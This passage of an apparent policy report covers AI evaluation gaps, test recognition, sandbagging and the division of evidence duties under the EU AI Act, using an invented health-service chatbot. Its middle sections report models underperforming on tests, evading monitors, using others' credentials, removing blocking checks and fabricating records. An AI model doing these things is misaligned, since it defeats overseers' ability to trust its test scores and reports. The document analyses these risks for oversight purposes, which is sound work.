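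If the simulated tools reply inconsistently, a model may recognise even a simulation based on real conversations as a test. These simulations also depend on records of past use, so they suit a new version of an existing product better than a product nobody has used.

### When a model performs below its ability

A model may also do worse in a test than it could. Researchers call this sandbagging when it is deliberate, and Bengio and colleagues note that experiments have produced it. The AI Security Institute has also raised the possibility that a person might manipulate a system to fail particular tests.

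Underperformance most weakens claims that a model can't do something, because those claims rest on low scores, and holding back can lower a score but not raise it. If a model scored 5% on the biosecurity official's test because it held back, its real ability could be anywhere above that. A larger test would measure the lowered score more precisely but wouldn't show how much higher the model could score.

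Holding back in tests is a smaller concern for the health service. Its safety case relies on what the chatbot does well, and a chatbot that held back would look worse than it is. The service would have a problem only if the chatbot recognised when it was being tested and performed better then than it did with patients.

OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra could underperform in tests undetected when the company pushed it to evade its monitors. A monitor that finds nothing suspicious therefore gives little assurance that the model performed as well as it could. The findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to do this, so they do not show that Astra underperforms unasked.

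Testers can reduce the doubt if they have enough access. The AI Security Institute asks developers for a version of the model that rarely refuses, the means to train it further, and the results of their own tests. Testers have reason to distrust a low score on a dangerous task if the model does well at harmless tasks that need similar skills, or if the score jumps after a little further training. If neither happens, the claim that the model cannot do the task is stronger but still unproven.

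### When the product is no longer the one tested

The AI Security Institute also lists developments that call for new tests:

- A model overtakes the previous best, either during training or after release.
- The developer changes the system significantly. It may update the model, connect it to web search or other software, train it for a special field, let it handle longer texts, or allow customers to train it themselves.
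- Outsiders discover something that affects the model, such as a better program for running agents or a new way round its safeguards.

Discoveries made elsewhere can make a test result out of date even if the product has not changed. The health service should therefore follow news about its model as well as notices from its supplier.

The way a model is used can change soon after its release. Within four weeks of releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. An agent that works continuously can encounter situations that never arise in a short conversation, so tests of short conversations would provide little evidence of how it behaves.

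A repeated test may also miss the effects of a small change. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, with errors that included unsafe medical advice and agreement with users' false beliefs, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same. If the health service asked its supplier for a more sympathetic chatbot and then repeated only a standard benchmark, it would probably miss the problem. It should repeat the tests for each hazard in its log, including conversations with frightened patients who have already decided that nothing is wrong.

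The service cannot test every arrangement. If the model, instructions, tools, filters and memory each came in three versions, there would be 3⁵ = 243 combinations. But it can test the arrangement it is about to release, record exactly what it contained, and require a new test before anyone changes a part. UK AISI reports that members of the international network of government testers recommend a similar precaution, which is to test with the kind of surrounding program that a real application would have, with a realistic balance between cost and performance.

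To ease time pressure before a release, the AI Security Institute has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model that resembles the final one. But nobody has settled how similar the two models must be for the results to carry over.

### When users or surroundings change

A product can become less safe without changing. In the invented safety case for the patient chatbot, 2,000 people with a true emergency used it each month, and just under 30 of them stayed at home on wrong advice even after the nurse's calls. If a heatwave raised the number of emergencies to 3,000 a month and every error rate stayed the same, about 44 people would stay at home, well over the limit of 30. The claim about patients would then be false, even though the tests had measured the chatbot correctly.

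People also adapt to a product. Patients who find the chatbot reliable for coughs may start asking it about chest pain instead of calling an ambulance. A trial of a few weeks is unlikely to show this.

For this reason, *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) argues that monitoring must accompany tests before release, and suggests that the findings from monitoring should improve later tests. For example, reports to the US Food and Drug Administration's incident database showed that some medical devices failed more often for patients of particular races, and this informed new guidelines on whom manufacturers should include in trials before release. The health service could likewise turn each missed emergency into new test cases.

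### Does testing in context solve the problem?

Researchers who judge safety in a particular use would test the actual product with the people it serves, such as patients. This directly addresses the differences between the model and the product, and between testers and real users. Researchers need to repeat the test when the product or its users change, but the first test at least measures safety in the intended use.

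A trial in ordinary use helps less with models that recognise tests. A real patient's message contains few signs of a test, and OpenAI's models suspected they were being tested much less often in real use. But the rare situations that matter most, such as an agent coming across somebody else's password, seldom occur in an ordinary trial. Testers usually have to stage them, and the staging may let the model recognise the test.

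Testing in context may not reveal hidden ability at all. Patients will not ask the chatbot how to grow a pathogen, and its filters would probably block the answer if they did. A year of safe conversations about coughs would give the biosecurity official no evidence of what the model could do for an attacker who had stolen it.

Proposals to close the evaluation gap have similar limits. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI policy site as its authors' own view, recommends the following:

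- a balance between standard tests and ones adapted to languages, cultures and uses
- tests throughout a system's life
- qualified examiners and clear reporting
- different tests for model developers and for the firms that use their models
- a trusted process for developing tests, with contributions from many countries and groups

These steps would help with changing products and unfamiliar users. None of them deals specifically with models that recognise tests or underperform in them.

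OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes a plan that addresses test recognition more directly. The plan combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which other AI agents use large amounts of computing power to look for bad behaviour. Fixed tests make it easy to compare versions, but a model may reason about how they are scored. Infobae reports that the audits found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records.

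Anthropic's 43% came from audits, though, which are themselves staged tests. Monitoring real use can show whether the staging distorted the result, but only for behaviour that the monitor can detect and that occurs often enough to measure. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI has begun to track the gap between its tests and real use. If developers published their predicted rates before each release and the observed rates afterwards, outsiders could see which tests had given accurate predictions and whether the others had given rates that were too high or too low.

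## Who must produce which evidence

Comparing predicted rates of misbehaviour with observed ones requires information from both the developer, which has the model and its test results, and the health service, which has the chatbot and the patients. The European Union's AI Act is the clearest example of a law that divides the work between them. It places one set of duties on developers of the most powerful general models and another on organisations that build or use risky applications.

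Under the Act, a company that develops a general model is a model provider. An organisation that builds an application and puts it into service under its own name is a system provider. An organisation that uses a system in its work is a deployer. If the health service were in the EU, it would be both the provider and the deployer of its chatbot.

### Two sets of duties in one law

| | General-purpose models with systemic risk | High-risk systems |
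|---|---|---|
| Who produces the evidence | The model's developer | Mainly whoever builds the system |
| Where the assessment starts | What the model can do, and the risks to the EU as a whole | The system's intended purpose |
| What they must do | Evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks and report serious incidents (Article 55) | Manage risks and test (Article 9), pass a conformity assessment (Article 43) and monitor the system after sale (Article 72) |
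| When the duties apply | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system |

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* quotes the definition of a systemic risk as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. The law presumes that a model has such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission's *Recital 114* says that developers should evaluate these models before first placing them on the market, and may use internal or independent testers.

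A conformity assessment checks whether a system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, the provider does this assessment itself. Deployers have lighter duties under Article 26, such as following the provider's instructions, assigning people to oversee the system and monitoring its operation.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but a few days before they took effect, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to the National Law Review, Annex III systems now have until 2 December 2027. AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (20 November 2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. It advises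 companies not to expect another extension, because the new dates are fixed. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the Omnibus only delayed them.

Either date could apply to the patient chatbot, since Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients and some medical software counts as a medical device. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. The Act already requires the chatbot to tell patients that they are talking to an AI. The Act does not yet require the health service to show that the advice is safe, though medical device law may.

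According to Legal 500, a system already in use before the relevant date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must eventually comply anyway. A private clinic could therefore launch a chatbot in November 2027 and stay outside the rules as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Replacing the underlying model might count as a significant change, which would give the clinic a reason to keep an old model.

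### What the developer has to show

Developers of models with systemic risk can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice or by other adequate means. CSET describes the Code's Safety and Security chapter as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects these developers to test their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text. Its Appendix 3 sets three standards for evaluations:

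- Internal validity: the result is as accurate as possible within the test, for example because the sample is large enough and the questions were not in the training data.
- External validity: testers can use the result as a proxy for how the model behaves outside the test.
- Reproducibility: others can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

External validity is the hardest to demonstrate. The Code suggests documenting how the test differs from the real world, but a list of differences doesn't measure their effect. A developer could record that its simulated tools gave inconsistent replies without knowing whether this made the model behave better or worse.

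Developers who follow the Code must test with at least the skill and resources of the attackers they are concerned about. Their tests must also match the model's expected use, including the tools that applications are likely to give it. The evaluations therefore cover both best performance and performance in expected use. They are required only for systemic risks, so a developer could comply without testing, for example, whether its model recognises a heart attack. The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

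Before release, the developer sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The report resembles a safety case and includes the kind of conditions that reviewers found missing from Google DeepMind's argument about scheming.

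Outside evaluators who are financially, operationally and managerially independent of the developer must also test the model. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. It also calls for adequate access, including, where appropriate, to a version with the fewest safeguards. The developer can proceed without outside evaluators if it searches early and finds nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says outside assessments can help confirm safety claims and add expertise, but recommends them only "where appropriate".

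Developers can also skip the outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher, apart from negligible differences, on tests of general and dangerous capabilities. This makes sense for the biosecurity official, because a less capable model gives an attacker less help. But a model that has become worse at medicine would also pass more easily, and it would be more dangerous for the health service.

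The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general models since 2 August 2026. Its powers include fines, according to Legal 500, and requests for information, access to models and recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter warned in 2025 that the AI Office would need many more skilled staff for this work. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the computing threshold within a few years.

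### California and companies' own promises

California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use internally. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law therefore mainly holds developers to their own commitments, which matters less if those commitments are weak.

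A fine for breaking promises could encourage developers to make vague ones. A developer that says only that it "may consider" pausing at a stated test score, instead of promising to pause, probably cannot visibly break its commitment. Stelling and colleagues found such wording in most frameworks, and found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stronger commitments are possible, since a company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

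Under SB 53, the health service could read about how the developer manages catastrophic risks, but it would not learn how often the model misses an emergency.

### What the health service does not receive

The EU's AI Act requires model providers to prepare different documents for regulators and for firms that build on their models. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the technical file that authorities can request includes the results of the model's evaluation. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists a separate set of documents for firms that build on the model, under Annex XII of the Act. These documents must help those firms understand the model's capabilities and limitations, but Annex XII does not list evaluation results as part of them.

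The health service might therefore know the model's input formats and intended tasks but not the conversation length at which it starts to forget instructions. Developers who follow the Code publish a summary of their risk report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Code encourages them to cooperate with downstream firms and says this may involve agreements to share information, so how much the health service learns depends largely on what it can negotiate.

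ISED's guidance on what evaluators should share would help here, because it also recommends stating which uses the results apply to and varying the level of detail by audience. The public would get enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments would get more sensitive information, and developers or system owners might get detailed findings, including vulnerabilities. As a system owner, the health service has a good claim to detailed findings that affect patients, but it does not need the questions from a test on biological weapons.

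Information also has to go back to the developer. Under the Code, a developer must report a death to the authorities within 10 days of learning that its model was involved, and serious harm to someone's health within 15 days. It will often learn of a patient's death only if the health service reports it, so the Code requires developers to tell downstream firms about any direct channels for reporting incidents. In return, the health service would want the developer to warn it when another customer's chatbot fails in a similar way.

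### The chatbot's evidence, item by item

The health service could divide the evidence like this:

| What it needs to know | Who can find out | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of failure, such as agreeing with a patient who insists that nothing is wrong | The developer, from its tests and its customers' reports | The developer tests other subjects and never looks for this failure |
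| Tested limits, such as languages and length of conversation | The developer | The results come from a version or setting that the chatbot does not use |
| Coming changes to the model | The developer | The update arrives before the service can repeat its tests |
| How many emergencies the chatbot misses | The service, with written cases and real patients | The trial includes too few emergencies |
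| How many errors the nurses catch | The service | The nurses become less careful after the trial |

The health service can test the model for itself, but only through the access the developer sells. If the chatbot fails to ask about chest pain, the service can discover this by testing it in many long conversations. The service cannot inspect the training data to find out why, and it may not know that the developer has already seen the same failure elsewhere.

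Notice of changes matters because a small decline can break the safety case. In the invented example, the chatbot missed 1% of fully described emergencies, and just under 30 people a month stayed at home after the nurse's calls. Suppose an update raises that 1% to 2%:

2,000 × (0.96 × 0.02 + 0.04 × 0.5) ≈ 78

The nurse's calls would halve this to about 39, still well over the limit of 30. The developer might never notice, since a one-point fall on a general benchmark of 1,000 questions could easily be due to chance. The contract should therefore let the service keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

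### When each side relied on the other

Suppose the developer tests its model in short conversations and, based on those tests, tells customers that it follows instructions reliably. The health service instructs the chatbot to ask every patient about chest pain but doesn't test it in long conversations. A man writes 40 messages about his stomach, the chatbot never asks about his chest, and he dies at home.

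The developer and the service each relied on the other for evidence that neither had produced. The developer can say that it never tested the model for medical use and that the service chose that use. The service can reply that the developer stated no limit on its claim, and that only the developer had data from thousands of customers.

Once the high-risk duties apply, the Act would place the main responsibility on the service as the system's provider. The service would have to test the chatbot for its purpose, and citing the developer's evaluation of systemic risks would not meet that duty. The developer would still be responsible for any failure to document the model's limitations. Whether the man's family receives compensation, and from whom, would depend on liability law and the contract.

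An organisation can also take on a provider's duties without building a system. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that deployers do so when they put their own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modify one, or repurpose an existing system for a high-risk use. A hospital that bought a general office assistant and set it up to sort emergency patients would take on these duties, even if the seller never meant it for that use.

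McDermid and colleagues consider it fundamental that safety evidence be traceable from the model to its use, partly because this helps to allocate responsibility. In this case, a record of the instruction, the developer's claim about it and the conversations that claim was based on would have revealed the missing test before the man wrote his first message.

### Outside assessors for applications

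An outside assessor could look for such gaps in an application. Singapore has tried this in a pilot that paired organisations using AI applications with specialist testers. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) develop a method that examines both how an organisation built a system and how well the system works. They describe audits as usually taking place after release and focusing on results and faults, whereas assurance continues throughout a system's life and is meant to help the organisation improve.

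The assessor first identifies the people responsible for the system, its users and the people it affects, then interviews them and collects data, code and documents. Next, the assessor rates each stage of the system's life from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate ratings for the process and the outcome. The report ends with one of four overall grades, the first of which means the assessor did not get enough access to judge.

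Kim and colleagues tried the method on two systems. They interviewed four people about a private firm's tool for labelling business documents, and seven about a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They also showed the method to six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance.

The interviews revealed problems that a test of the model alone would probably miss. Managers had pushed for the document tool partly to show that the business was doing something with AI, though they had little evidence that it was feasible. The team had not properly consulted the intended users, who responded poorly to the tool in testing, and the firm never deployed it. In the housing project, a user wanted to know what effect the model had on people but could not find out. Staff turnover had also left gaps in what each team knew about earlier decisions, which is a reason to begin assurance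 early.

The evidence that the method works is only preliminary. Kim and colleagues did not collect data on the systems' performance, so they tried only the part of the method that examines process. They also used interviews about the document tool to design the rating scale, then applied the scale to the same tool. The experts judged the method after a ten-minute presentation, and nobody from the affected communities took part. A centre sponsored by the accounting firm PwC helped fund the study, and accounting firms could profit from a market for such assessments.

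The method would also need changes to suit the patient chatbot, because it includes stages for collecting data and building a model, and the health service did neither. Three experts recommended changes for organisations that use another company's model, such as adding a role for "integrators" or skipping some stages. The assessor would then need evidence from the developer for the skipped stages, which raises the problem of access again. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with volunteering for an outside assessment, so such assessments may remain rare unless a regulator or a large customer demands them.

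### Where the main duty should lie

The case for putting most of the duty on developers rests on knowledge and cost. Suppose 500 organisations build on the same model and each pays €20,000 to test whether it retains instructions in long conversations. Together they would spend €10 million to answer a question that the developer could answer once for €20,000. A small clinic might not know how to run such a test at all. Regulators can also supervise a dozen developers more easily than thousands of hospitals, banks and schools.

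The case for making deployers produce most of the evidence is that they know how the model is used and can change that use. The developer cannot find out how the health service's patients describe chest pain, and has no control over whether a nurse is on duty. If the developer had to answer for every harm in every application, it might ban medical uses or train the model to refuse medical questions, which would also deprive patients of good advice. McDermid and colleagues write that in traditional safety engineering, the people who design a system do much of the analysis because they can see how it works, and that the scrutiny is generally more independent when the possible harm is greater. In the chatbot's case, some of those designers work for the developer and others for the health service.

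Each organisation should produce the evidence that only it can obtain, or that it can obtain much more cheaply than the others. The health service should still answer for the decision to offer the chatbot to patients, since it can withhold the chatbot if the evidence is too weak. But this is fair only if the service has a right to see the developer's relevant results and to be told of changes. Otherwise, it would be responsible for risks that only the developer knew about.

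If the model's weights are published, the service could keep the tested version for as long as it liked, so no update would arrive unannounced. But the developer may not know that the service is using the model, and then could not warn it directly about a newly discovered fault. Somebody at the service would have to watch for reports of faults and have the authority to switch the chatbot off.
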